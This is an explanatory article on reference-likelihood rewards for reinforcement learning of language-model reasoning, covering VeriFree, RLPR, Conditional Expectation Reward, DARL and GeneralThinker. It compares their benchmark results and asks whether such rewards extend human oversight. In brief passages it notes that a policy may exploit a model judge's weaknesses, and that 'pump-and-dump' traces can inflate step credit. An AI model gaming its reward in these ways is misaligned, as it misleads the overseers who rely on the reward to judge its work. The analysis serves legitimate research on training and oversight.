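# Whether Reference-Likelihood Rewards Extend Oversight to Tasks Without Verifiers

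## What is a reference-likelihood reward, and what would count as extending oversight?

A reference-likelihood reward trains a language model by scoring the reasoning it writes before its answer. The score depends on how probable that reasoning makes the reference, an answer that a person has already written. Since neither a program nor a person has to check the model's own answer, researchers have proposed such rewards for proofs, stories, medicine and other work that is hard to check.

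Oversight means people's ability to steer or check what a model learns and does. Providing it is an old problem in AI safety, because people can read and judge only a small share of what AI systems now produce. Human writing is plentiful, though, and if the proposed reward could turn some of it into supervision, limited human effort might go further. How much further depends on what the reward measures and what counts as extending oversight.

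### How reinforcement learning scores reasoning

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. That text contains many answers but little of the reasoning that led to them. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason reinforcement learning has become the main way to train reasoning. Because the model has few written reasoning traces to copy, it produces its own, and training makes the useful ones more likely.

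Given a prompt x, the model in training (the policy, written π) samples a reasoning trace z and then an answer a. A reward function R assigns the attempt a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward over many prompts and attempts. In the common methods, the policy makes several attempts at the same prompt, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Tokens in above-average attempts become more probable, and tokens in below-average attempts become less probable. The reward therefore only needs to distinguish between attempts at the same prompt. If all of them get the same reward, the comparison makes none of their reasoning more or less probable.

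Oversight works well on tasks that have a verifier, meaning a program or rule that decides whether an answer is correct. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which a program extracts the final answer, compares it with the stored one, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests instead. The check is automatic and applies the same standard to every attempt, which largely explains why reasoning training has advanced most in mathematics and programming.

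Open-ended work is hard to check with a verifier. A request for a legal memo has many good answers, and an answer may meet one part of the request and miss another. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) discusses this difficulty in some detail. A judge (a person or another model) can grade each answer instead, but this costs money, and the policy may learn to exploit a model judge's weaknesses. Verifiers also have a drawback on the tasks they suit. Piao and Park (2026) point out in *GeneralThinker* that a reward of 1 or 0 treats responses of very different quality alike. For example, a sound derivation with an error in the last line gets the same 0 as nonsense.

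### The reward itself

A reference-likelihood reward is computed from the reference answer a*, not the sampled answer a. After the policy writes a trace z, the training program appends a* and runs the model over the combined text. At each position in a*, the model assigns a probability to the token the human author used, given the prompt x, the trace and the earlier part of the reference. The product of these probabilities is π(a*|x,z), the probability that the policy would write exactly the reference after that trace. The reward is a function of this product or of the individual token probabilities.

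The two simplest choices of reward are the probability of the reference answer, which Zhou and colleagues use in VeriFree, and its logarithm. Computing either takes one pass of the model over a known text, and the policy need not produce an answer during training, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues note. This saves computation, but it also means the reward carries no direct information about what the policy would have answered.

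The update to the policy usually has two parts. For the log-probability reward, Kwiatkowski and colleagues write its direction as

log π(a*|x,z) · ∇ log π(z|x) + ∇ log π(a*|x,z),

where ∇ marks the change in the policy's parameters that would raise the quantity after it. The left-hand term strengthens traces in proportion to their reward. The right-hand term makes the reference more probable after whatever trace the policy happened to write, and it closely resembles supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict the reference directly. So when a model improves under such a reward, it may have learned to reason better or it may simply have imitated the references, and one has to look at the experiment to tell which.

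Zhou and colleagues suspect that the imitation term can do harm. In their example, a trace ends with seven apples remaining, but the reference is "6". The update above still trains the policy to write "6" after that trace, which teaches it to disregard its own reasoning. Their method multiplies the imitation term by the reference's probability, so the term has little effect when the trace makes "6" unlikely. They hypothesize that this is why their variant did better, but the example alone cannot settle whether they are right.

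### A worked example

Without any reasoning, the model might give the three tokens of a reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. After a certain reasoning trace, it might give them 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The trace has made the first token much easier to predict and left the other two unchanged.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Without the trace | With the trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the reference | Product of the three token probabilities | 0.05 | 0.20 |
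| Log-probability | Natural logarithm of the product | −3.00 | −1.61 |
| Average log-probability | Log-probability divided by three | −1.00 | −0.54 |
| Average token probability | Mean of the three token probabilities | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | Exponential of minus the average log-probability | 2.71 | 1.71 |

The log-probability rises by log 0.20 − log 0.05 = log 4, or 1.39, and perplexity falls from 2.71 to 1.71. A perplexity of 2.71 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens at each position, so lower perplexity is better.

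Each row of the table is the basis of a published reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) groups these rewards as "reference-anchored" signals. RLPR takes the average token probability with the trace and subtracts the average without it, which gives 0.20 here. VR-CLI, designed for predicting the next chapter of a book, uses the percentage fall in perplexity, which is 37% here. NOVER ranks traces by perplexity adjusted for trace length.

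All of these rewards favour the trace in this example, but to different degrees. If the reference had been a thousand times less probable in both conditions, at 0.00005 and 0.0002, the log gain would still be 1.39, but the difference in probability would shrink from 0.15 to 0.00015. This contrast becomes very important with long references.

Subtracting the no-trace score, by contrast, often changes nothing. All attempts at a prompt have the same no-trace score, so it cancels when the program compares each attempt with the group average. If a second trace had left the reference's probability at 0.05, the two traces would differ by 1.39 in log-probability with or without the subtraction.

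### Credit for single steps

The same calculation can run after each step of a trace instead of once at the end. The step gain is the increase in the reference's log-probability when one more step is added. Suppose the trace above has two steps, and the probability of the reference rises from 0.05 to 0.10 after the first and to 0.20 after the second. Each step doubles the probability, so each gain is log 2, or about 0.69, and the two gains sum to the total of 1.39.

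The gains from each step always sum to the total gain in log-probability. Let ℓ₀ be the log-probability before any reasoning and ℓₖ its value after step k, so that step k gains ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁. When the gains are added up over all K steps, the intermediate values cancel, leaving ℓ_K − ℓ₀. Splitting a trace into more steps therefore doesn't change the total credit, only how it is divided among the steps. Differences in plain probability also sum to the total change (0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15), but they would give the second step twice the credit of the first, even though each step doubles the probability.

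The quantity has several uses. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of it to spread a length penalty over a trace according to how much each step contributed. *IG-Search* (2026) applies it to web search by comparing the answer's log-probability given the documents a model retrieved with its log-probability given random documents. Papers in this line tend to call the result "information gain". *IG-Search* notes that the quantity is a log-likelihood ratio for one fixed answer, unlike Shannon's information gain, which averages over possible answers. This distinction deserves more attention, because "information" suggests that the model has learned something true.

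Crediting only positive step gains can also over-reward a trace. In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worry about "pump-and-dump", in which a trace lowers the reference's probability and then restores it. If the probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then rises to 0.20, the raw gains are −1.61 and +3.00, which sum to 1.39. Crediting only the positive step would give 3.00, more than twice the net gain. Wang and colleagues give credit only when a step takes the log-probability above its previous maximum, which yields 0 and 1.39. This rule can still over-reward a trace that ends below its peak. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and then falls to 0.10, the credit is still 1.39, although the net gain is only 0.69.

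Assigning credit to individual steps seemed to help in their experiments. They trained a three-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over four text benchmarks. Scoring the whole trace once by the reference's likelihood gave 60.5%, and scoring it step by step gave 63.0%. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward gave 63.9%, and the full method, which combines step gains with a correctness reward, reached 65.1%. These are single runs, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

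A positive step gain shows that the author's text became easier for this model to predict at this stage of training. It does not show that the step is true. Two errors that cancel can lead to the right number, and a step that merely guesses the conclusion will raise the conclusion's probability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematically invalid step can receive credit in this way, which is why they keep a separate reward for correct answers. The gain also depends on the author's wording, so a trace that leads to a correct paraphrase may receive too little credit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes this weakness of probability rewards in its synthesis of the field.

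The link between the reward and correctness can be loose. *CIGPO* (2026) trained agents that read evidence over several turns and gave them an information-gain reward at each turn. The total gain averaged 4.06 across 1,811 attempts with correct answers and 2.10 across 1,251 well-formed attempts with plainly wrong answers. The gain clearly carries information about success, though the paper warns that part of the gap may come from easier questions. A positive gain alone does little to show that an answer is correct.

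### Three meanings of extending oversight

People who hope that such rewards will extend oversight may want a training signal for tasks that had none, a check on each output the model gives, or supervision of work that people cannot evaluate. Evidence that the rewards provide one of these is only weak evidence that they provide the others.

The training signal is the most modest of the three. It fits a 2016 definition of scalable oversight from Amodei and colleagues, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarises as the effective use of limited human oversight in training. A person writes one reference for a prompt, and the training program uses it to score every trace the policy produces for that prompt. This reduces the human work of grading, but someone still has to write the reference, and Yang and colleagues observe that providing a separate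 answer for every task is still close to supervising each instance by hand.

SFT also trains on references without a verifier or a judge. A fair test should therefore compare the reward with SFT on the same references, as well as with an untrained model.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as people deliberately monitoring the system and intervening when needed. It distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on a particular patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer retraining the system after noticing a decline over many cases. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems, partly prompted the paper.

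A reference-likelihood reward could help retrain the model, but it cannot do the radiologist's job. A new patient has no reference report, and a hospital that already had a correct report would not need the model's. Replacing a* with the model's own answer would not solve this, because the reward would then measure the model's agreement with itself, as Wang and colleagues point out.

The most ambitious meaning of extending oversight is supervising work that people cannot evaluate. Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adopts a similar definition. Researchers have proposed several protocols for this, but *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production. Meanwhile, *The 2026 Singapore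 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight.

A reference-likelihood reward would credit a reasoning trace that no human could follow, as long as the trace made the reference more probable. In that respect, the reward extends beyond what people can evaluate. But the reference is still a text that a person was able to write, and the probabilities come from the model being trained. To show that the reward supervises work beyond human evaluation, an experiment would need tasks on which the model's answers are better than the references, and an independent way to establish that they are.

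## Can it stand in for a verifier when the reference is a short answer?

The case for reference-likelihood rewards is strongest when the reference is a number, a name or a few words. Under one assumption, the probability reward for such references exactly equals the average result of checking the policy's answers with an ordinary verifier. Zhou and colleagues built VeriFree on this equality, and several later methods try to restore it where the assumption fails.

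### Why the probability equals an average check

Suppose that exactly one string counts as correct, namely the reference a*. After a trace z, the policy samples an answer a, and a verifier gives 1 if a is identical to a* and 0 otherwise. The average of this reward over all the answers the policy might write is

Σₐ π(a|x,z) · 1[a = a*] = π(a*|x,z).

1[a = a*] equals 1 when the strings match and 0 when they don't, so only the reference's term remains in the sum. If the policy would write "6" after a certain trace 70% of the time, and "6" is the reference, a verifier would give a reward of 1 in 70% of samples. The probability reward gives 0.7 without sampling an answer to check.

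A single check is a noisy measurement of that 0.7, because it returns 0 or 1 with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Computing the probability directly removes this variance, though the noise from sampling traces remains. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's estimate of the training direction likewise agrees on average with the verifier-based one and never has a higher variance. Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellization, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given what one already knows.

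The gain should be largest on hard questions. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts, and each trace gives the reference a probability of about 1%. A verifier will reject all eight answers about 92% of the time, so the attempts will get the same reward and the group comparison can't rank them. The reference probabilities might still range from 0.5% to 2%, which is enough to rank the traces. But a difference that small could come from better reasoning or merely from a hint about the right unit.

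VeriFree's update multiplies both of its parts by the reference's probability:

π(a*|x,z) · [∇ log π(z|x) + ∇ log π(a*|x,z)].

The first term in the brackets makes the trace more likely. The second is the imitation term, which has little weight after a trace that makes the reference unlikely. Verifier-based training also imitates correct answers, because when the policy samples the correct answer, the reward of 1 makes the answer's tokens more likely along with the trace. VeriFree computes the average of that effect.

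For the trace term, Zhou and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts at the same question. Without this step, final accuracy fell by more than 3%. How the trace is joined to the reference also matters, because a tokenizer may merge the last character of the tag that opens the answer with whatever follows it, and the scored tokens can then differ from those the policy wrote. Cutting the trace just before the tag's closing bracket avoids this problem. Training was unstable when the cut was at the full tag.

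### When several answers are right

The identity fails when more than one string is correct. If C is the set of correct answers, a good verifier's average reward is the sum of π(a|x,z) over every a in C, and VeriFree includes only one of those terms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of 8/5 and 1.6, which are two ways to write the same answer.

Leaving out equivalent answers can reverse the ranking of two traces. Suppose that after one trace the policy writes "8/5" 30% of the time, "1.6" 60% of the time and something wrong the other 10%. After another trace it writes "8/5" half the time and something wrong the other half. A verifier that accepts both forms gives the first trace an average reward of 0.9 and the second 0.5. With "8/5" as the reference, VeriFree gives the first 0.3 and the second 0.5, so training strengthens the worse trace. VeriFree doesn't use the policy's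 own answer to compute the reward, so that answer can't correct the mistake.

Rule-based verifiers also reject correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they are almost always right when they accept a mathematical answer, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58%. *AutoVerifier* (2026) adds that exact matching becomes less adequate as models' responses grow longer and more varied. VeriFree's identity is with an exact-match checker, the strictest kind. The identity is therefore least reassuring in subjects like general science, where people most want to do without a verifier.

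A correct response may differ from the reference only in wording. If the question is "Is quantum physics deterministic?" and the reference is "No", a policy may reply that quantum physics is not deterministic. Questions with several different right answers are harder. Asked to name a mammal that lays eggs, a policy may say "echidna" when the reference is "platypus", and no rule about wording will match the two.

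Zhou and colleagues reply that a single reference gives enough signal in practice. To test this, they had a stronger model answer the questions in a mathematics training set and kept the answers that a rule-based checker marked correct, which gave them several acceptable strings for each question. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the extra strings. The extra strings improved results only slightly across four mathematics tests.

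A plausible reason for this is that the reward only has to rank attempts at the same question. If the reference's wording gets about a third of the probability on correct answers after every trace, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can be wrong when some traces lead to one wording and others to another, as in the 8/5 example. Mathematical answers have few forms, and a policy soon learns which form a dataset uses, so the experiment tested the assumption where it was most likely to hold. It didn't test questions with several different right answers.

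The harm from rejecting correct answers isn't always slight. *Checking the Checkers* lists a study of a rule-based verifier in which fixing the wrongful rejections raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. That 2.64-point gain is larger than most differences between the methods below.

### VeriFree against a trained verifier

For the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues took three Qwen3 base models, which had only been trained to predict text, and trained them on about 61,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection that covers many school and university subjects. They kept only questions whose reference had fewer than seven tokens. They also used a larger model to remove noisy items, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of wrong answer keys.

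The main baseline was a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, fine-tuned to check whether a policy's answer is equivalent to the reference. Both tests in the table use multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro covers fourteen subject groups, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

| Test | Model size | Before training (%) | Trained with the verifier (%) | Trained with VeriFree (%) |
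| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 1.7 billion | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| SuperGPQA | 4 billion | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 8 billion | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Zhou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) say that VeriFree matches and even surpasses verifier-based methods. The table supports "matches" well but "surpasses" less well, because VeriFree leads by only about a point or less and the two runs differed in more than the source of the reward. The verifier-based method's reward also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers whose length differed from the reference's. Still, both methods gained at least six points over the untrained model in every comparison, and VeriFree did so without a second model in memory.

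Zhou and colleagues also report that, during training, accuracy on MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.82 with the average probability the policy gave to the training references. They take this to mean that the probability is a good measure of reasoning ability. This is weak support, because I expect any two quantities that rise during training to correlate.

### Longer references and unlikely tokens

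VeriFree's seven-token limit excludes most references people would want to use. A product of token probabilities shrinks as the reference grows, and one unlikely token can dominate it. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) illustrates this with two sets of token probabilities, (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that a synonym could cause, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the average token probability as its reward and sets no limit on length.

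VeriFree's identity doesn't hold for the average, because the average isn't the probability of any event. Suppose the reference is "The treatment is not safe", and a trace gives "not" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other four words 0.95. The average is 0.76, although the policy would almost never write that answer. A trace that raised "not" to 0.95 would still score 0.19 higher, but in a fifty-token reference the same change to the decisive word would add only 0.019.

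RLPR also drops VeriFree's imitation term, so the reference affects training only through the reward. Each update strengthens or weakens the policy's own response, including its answer, so a wrong answer after a good trace is reinforced along with the trace. Since the score doesn't depend on that answer, the effect cancels out over many samples and adds only noise. RLPR is a somewhat cleaner test of reasoning than VeriFree because the policy never trains directly on the reference's words.

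Yu and colleagues add two steps. The first, which they call debiasing, subtracts the no-trace score and sets negative results to zero. Since the subtraction cancels within a group of attempts, any benefit must come from the zero floor, which gives all harmful traces the same reward. The second step removes prompts on which all attempts get similar rewards, using a threshold based on the recent average spread of rewards. Such prompts are usually too easy or too hard for the model to learn much from.

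To test each choice, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older base model with seven billion parameters, on 77,000 non-mathematical WebInstruct prompts. On TheoremQA, a benchmark of questions about applying theorems in mathematics and science, the full method scored 55.4, compared with 52.7 without debiasing and 52.5 without filtering. Replacing the average with sequence likelihood lowered the score to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4.

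The most direct evidence that the reward can replace a verifier is a comparison with human judgements. Yu and colleagues had people judge eight responses to each of 100 prompts, half of them mathematical, and used AUC to measure how well each reward separated correct responses from incorrect ones. AUC is the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A rule-based verifier reached 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, while the trained verifier reached 0.92 and 0.69. The average token probability beat the trained verifier by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general questions, even when computed by a model with half a billion parameters.

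The reward achieved this without using the answers it was ranking, presumably because the answer is usually clear from the trace. The sample is small, and its responses came from a fixed model. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a verifier's errors change as the policy's outputs shift during training.

RLPR averaged 53.6 across seven reasoning tests, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based verifier on the same base model, 52.0 for General Reasoner, which trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, and 49.4 for VeriFree. Yu and colleagues highlight RLPR's 7.6-point lead over VeriFree on TheoremQA, although the scores in their table, 55.4 and 47.6, differ by 7.8. RLPR's lead over VeriFree on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, was 7.5 points.

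Zhou and colleagues had published VeriFree results only for Qwen3, so Yu and colleagues ran the method themselves, using its official code and the better of two prompts. Prompt wording affected VeriFree a good deal, with one prompt lowering its score by 8.0 points in a separate test on a smaller model. The two methods also differ in their length limit and imitation term, so the lead doesn't measure the effect of averaging alone.

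### Credit for the answer the policy wrote

Averaging makes the reward less sensitive to an odd token, but it still ignores the policy's answer. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring that answer back. Their reward measures how probable the reference is after the kind of trace that leads to the policy's answer. For an answer a, and sampled traces z₁ to z_M on the same question, it is

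R(a) = Σⱼ π(a|x,zⱼ) · π(a*|x,zⱼ) / Σⱼ π(a|x,zⱼ).

This is an average of the reference's probability, weighted most heavily towards the traces that favour the answer *a*. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for the question about quantum physics. The three middle columns give the probability of each answer after each of three traces.

| Answer | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Reward |
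| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No" (the reference) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

An exact-match verifier would give these answers 1, 0 and 0. The new reward gives the paraphrase almost the same score as the reference, because the same traces lead to both. Xiao and colleagues prove that the new reward's average over the policy's answers nevertheless equals the average exact-match reward. In effect, the method moves some credit from exact matches to answers that tend to follow from the same reasoning.

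An answer can follow from the same reasoning and still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, and the wrong answer 13 scored 0.313. Xiao and colleagues see the score for 13 as useful partial credit for a near miss. It may well be, if the traces that led to 13 were sound until a slip in counting, but the same calculation would reward any mistake that the policy often makes alongside the right answer.

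The method also handles differences in wording better than questions with several different right answers. If the reference is "platypus", the answer "echidna" may receive little reward, because traces that lead to "echidna" may rarely lead to "platypus".

*DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses that second problem by adding a bonus to RLPR's reward. It compares r(a), the average token probability of the policy's answer, with r(a*), that of the reference, after the same trace. If r(a) is lower than r(a*) by no more than a tenth of r(a*), the policy's answer gets a bonus proportional to the gap. The rationale is that if the policy gives the two answers similar probabilities, they probably agree.

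That inference can fail when the policy gives opposing answers similar probabilities. After an inconclusive trace, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.48 and "no" 0.45. If the reference is "yes" and the policy answers "no", it still gets the bonus even though its answer contradicts the reference.

The bonus is also tiny. At the default weight of 0.01, it never exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the gap can't exceed 0.1. Differences that small can matter when all attempts in a group have nearly equal rewards, since training rescales rewards within the group. Even so, the reported effects are surprisingly large. The average on three tests of logic, code and writing rose from 59.19 without the bonus to 62.64 with it, but was only 60.20 when the weight was raised to 0.05. This uneven response suggests that part of the gain is due to chance.

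Huang and colleagues found some direct evidence that the policy had become less tied to the reference's wording. They had another model rewrite the references, checked 2,000 of the rewrites by hand, and found that the DARL-trained policy gave the rewrites a higher probability than the RLPR-trained policy did.

### Conflicting rankings

Each paper ranks its own method above the earlier reference-likelihood methods it tests, but the papers disagree on how the other methods rank. In the table below, the first column of scores is from Yu and colleagues and covers seven reasoning tests. The two middle columns are from Xiao and colleagues, who trained on 50,000 non-mathematical questions and used six tests. The last column is from Huang and colleagues and covers seven tests of logic, code and writing.

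| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, logic, code and writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 40.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 18.1 |
| Exact match | – | 46.5 | 49.5 | – |
| Rule-based verifier | 52.6 | 47.6 | 51.7 | 35.9 |
| Model-based verifier | 52.0 | 47.7 | 51.8 | – |
| VeriFree | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.4 | 43.6 |
| RLPR | 53.6 | – | – | 37.0 |
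| Conditional Expectation Reward | – | 48.7 | 52.3 | – |
| DARL | – | – | – | 46.5 |

The last column omits the model-based verifier because five of the seven scores Huang and colleagues report for it are identical to those of a different model.

VeriFree trails RLPR by four points in the first column and leads it by more than six in the last. It scores below exact match in the middle columns, even though the identity implies that the two rewards have the same objective and that VeriFree's updates are less noisy. Reference length may be one reason, since Xiao and colleagues describe selecting questions by subject and difficulty but don't mention limiting references to seven tokens. When they trained on mathematics instead, VeriFree beat exact match by 5.0 points on the smaller model and 3.8 on the larger.

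Their timings also complicate the claim that VeriFree saves computation. Training took 58.7 hours with VeriFree, 57.5 with the model-based verifier and 45.2 with exact match. Conditional Expectation Reward took 67.4 hours in its best-scoring version, which used sixteen traces per question.

Small leads in these papers are weak evidence that one reward is better than another. Zhou and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-4B at 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Xiao and colleagues measured it at 42.0, a wider gap than most of those between rival rewards. A single test can also produce most of a lead in average score. DARL's average over six reasoning tests is 1.3 points higher than RLPR's, and almost all of that difference comes from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems.

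Piao and Park avoid some of these difficulties by changing only the training objective. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 21,204 general and mathematical questions, using either a right-or-wrong reward or the log-probability of the reference. On seven tests of mathematics and science, the model scored 31.5 with either reward, up from 28.8 before training. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, it scored 34.6 with the right-or-wrong reward and 36.4 with the log-probability. For this small model, the reference-likelihood reward did as well as a verifier on tests where answers are easy to check and slightly better on the others.

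The full method, GeneralThinker, also divides the credit among the tokens of a trace. It compares each token's probability under the policy when the policy is shown the reference in advance with its probability under a frozen copy of the original model that hasn't seen the reference. Tokens that fit the known answer better than the rest of the trace get extra credit. Limits on the adjustment keep single tokens from dominating and a good trace from losing its positive credit.

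GeneralThinker scored 34.0 on the mathematics and science tests and 37.0 on the general ones. More than half of its lead over the plain log-probability reward in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, where it solved 12 of 40 problems compared with 8. Using the token-level credit without its limits lowered the score on the general tests from 36.4 to 34.3. Piao and Park warn that the signal may favour tokens that merely reveal the answer or match its format. They didn't run VeriFree or RLPR as complete systems, so their results don't show whether the ranking above is correct.

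Some of the improvement may also come from how the models present their answers. Piao and Park count only exact matches to the key as correct, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores ranged from 15.0 before training to 20.5 after. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would give 25%. If the test kept that format, many answers must have been marked wrong for reasons other than scientific errors, and learning to state a final answer properly would raise the score.

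### Transfer across subjects, or reach into uncheckable work?

The evidence for transfer across subjects is fairly good. VeriFree raised the eight-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score in all the named subjects, including law (31.4 to 37.3) and philosophy (48.7 to 54.9), though the gains were larger in mathematics (75.0 to 85.3) and physics (62.1 to 73.1). When Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data, the model still improved on mathematics tests. RLPR also trained without mathematical prompts, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 63.0 to 78.0 on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

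The reward accounts for only part of this. Training with a rule-based verifier on the same kind of general data produced a score of 76.5 on MATH-500. Yu and colleagues also separated the effects of data and reward. On TheoremQA, moving from mathematical to general training questions with a rule-based verifier raised the score from 50.3 to 52.2, and switching to RLPR's reward raised it to 55.4. On Minerva, changing the data added 4.3 points and changing the reward added 1.6. Broader questions help with either reward, though they seem to help somewhat more with the reference-likelihood reward.

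These experiments show that one can train without a verifier on questions for which a tolerable verifier already exists, but not that the reward works where answers can't be checked. Most of the test questions are multiple-choice or have a short answer, because researchers need to score them easily. The training questions were also checkable, at least roughly. Yu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both compared their methods with rule-based and model-based verifiers, which usually came within a point or two of the best method. Training without a verifier still saves the work of writing rules for every subject, and it rewards correct answers that the rules would reject.

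Writing is the main exception among the tests. Huang and colleagues used WritingBench, where a model trained as a critic grades the text. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.3 before training, 54.5 after training with a rule-based verifier, 67.5 with RLPR, 69.5 with VeriFree and 70.9 with DARL. These are large gains for models trained on reasoning questions. But the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 80.7, so much of the improvement may come from the base model learning to follow a request and finish its answer. The scores also depend on the critic, and the experiment didn't test whether human-written stories or essays would make good training targets, because it used none as references.

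The main comparisons in these papers also leave out SFT on the same references. A test of whether reference-likelihood rewards extend to tasks without verifiers would have to include that baseline and train on references too long and varied for any rule to check, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues did in their controlled comparison.

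## Does it still teach reasoning when the reference is a long text?

Proofs and chapters run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a policy has almost no chance of reproducing them word for word. The probability reward measures that chance, so it gives the policy nothing to learn from. The log-probability reward still works as a training signal, but in a controlled comparison, models trained with it on long references stopped reasoning and imitated the text. Two other experiments, one on proofs and one on novels, had better results, though there are reasons to be cautious about both.

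### Vanishing probabilities

Suppose a proof has 500 tokens and the policy gives them an average log-probability of −1.1, about what a three-billion-parameter Llama model reached on proofs in the experiments below. The log-probability of the whole proof is 500 × −1.1 = −550, so its probability is e^−550, or about 10^−239, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

A much better trace barely changes the reward. If it raises the proof's log-probability to −545, the proof becomes 148 times as probable, but its probability is still only about 2 × 10^−237. VeriFree also multiplies its imitation term by this probability, so the policy doesn't learn the reference's wording either. Some training methods divide each reward by the spread of rewards within the group, which could in principle restore the scale, but one trace would then get nearly all the credit. Raising the log-probability by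 an average of 0.01 per token over 500 tokens is enough to make the reference 148 times as probable.

The log-probability reward avoids this problem because it still differs by 5 between the two traces above, however improbable the proof is. RLPR's average token probability also remains usable, since an average doesn't shrink as the text grows.

In a sum over a long text, wording can also outweigh ideas. Once a reference proof has stated its key lemma, the model can use that statement to predict the rest, so having the lemma in the trace adds little further reward. Suppose the lemma takes up ten tokens, and a good trace raises the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.8. This adds 10 × log 8, or about 20.8, to the log-probability. If the trace also shifts the model's predictions toward a slightly different style, and each of the other 490 tokens loses 0.05 in log-probability, the total loss is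 24.5, and the trace would score lower than no trace at all despite containing the lemma.

### The same rewards on short and long references

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with three billion parameters. Two of their four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short mathematical answers. The other two have mostly long references. NuminaProof pairs about 50,000 theorems with proofs, and Alpaca pairs about 50,000 general instructions with responses.

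The table below shows results for Llama on MATH, where the policy generated 32 traces per question. Greedy accuracy is the share of correct answers when the model always picks its most probable next token. Sampled accuracy is the share correct when it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

| Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity of the reference | Trace length (tokens) |
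| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 327 |
| SFT | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 321 |
| Probability reward | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 314 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 320 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 299 |

The log-probability reward does as well as a right-or-wrong reward on greedy accuracy, and far better than SFT. The SFT model answers without a reasoning trace, so its low score mostly shows that these problems require reasoning. Part of the rise from 17.1% probably comes from learning the answer format, because only exact matches count as correct.

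The other settings look similar. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that every reference-likelihood reward beat the right-or-wrong reward when the policy wrote 32 traces. But in their results for Qwen on DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward scored 37.9%, below the right-or-wrong reward's 38.3%. The log-probability reward's largest lead was 3.9 points, for Llama on DeepScaleR.

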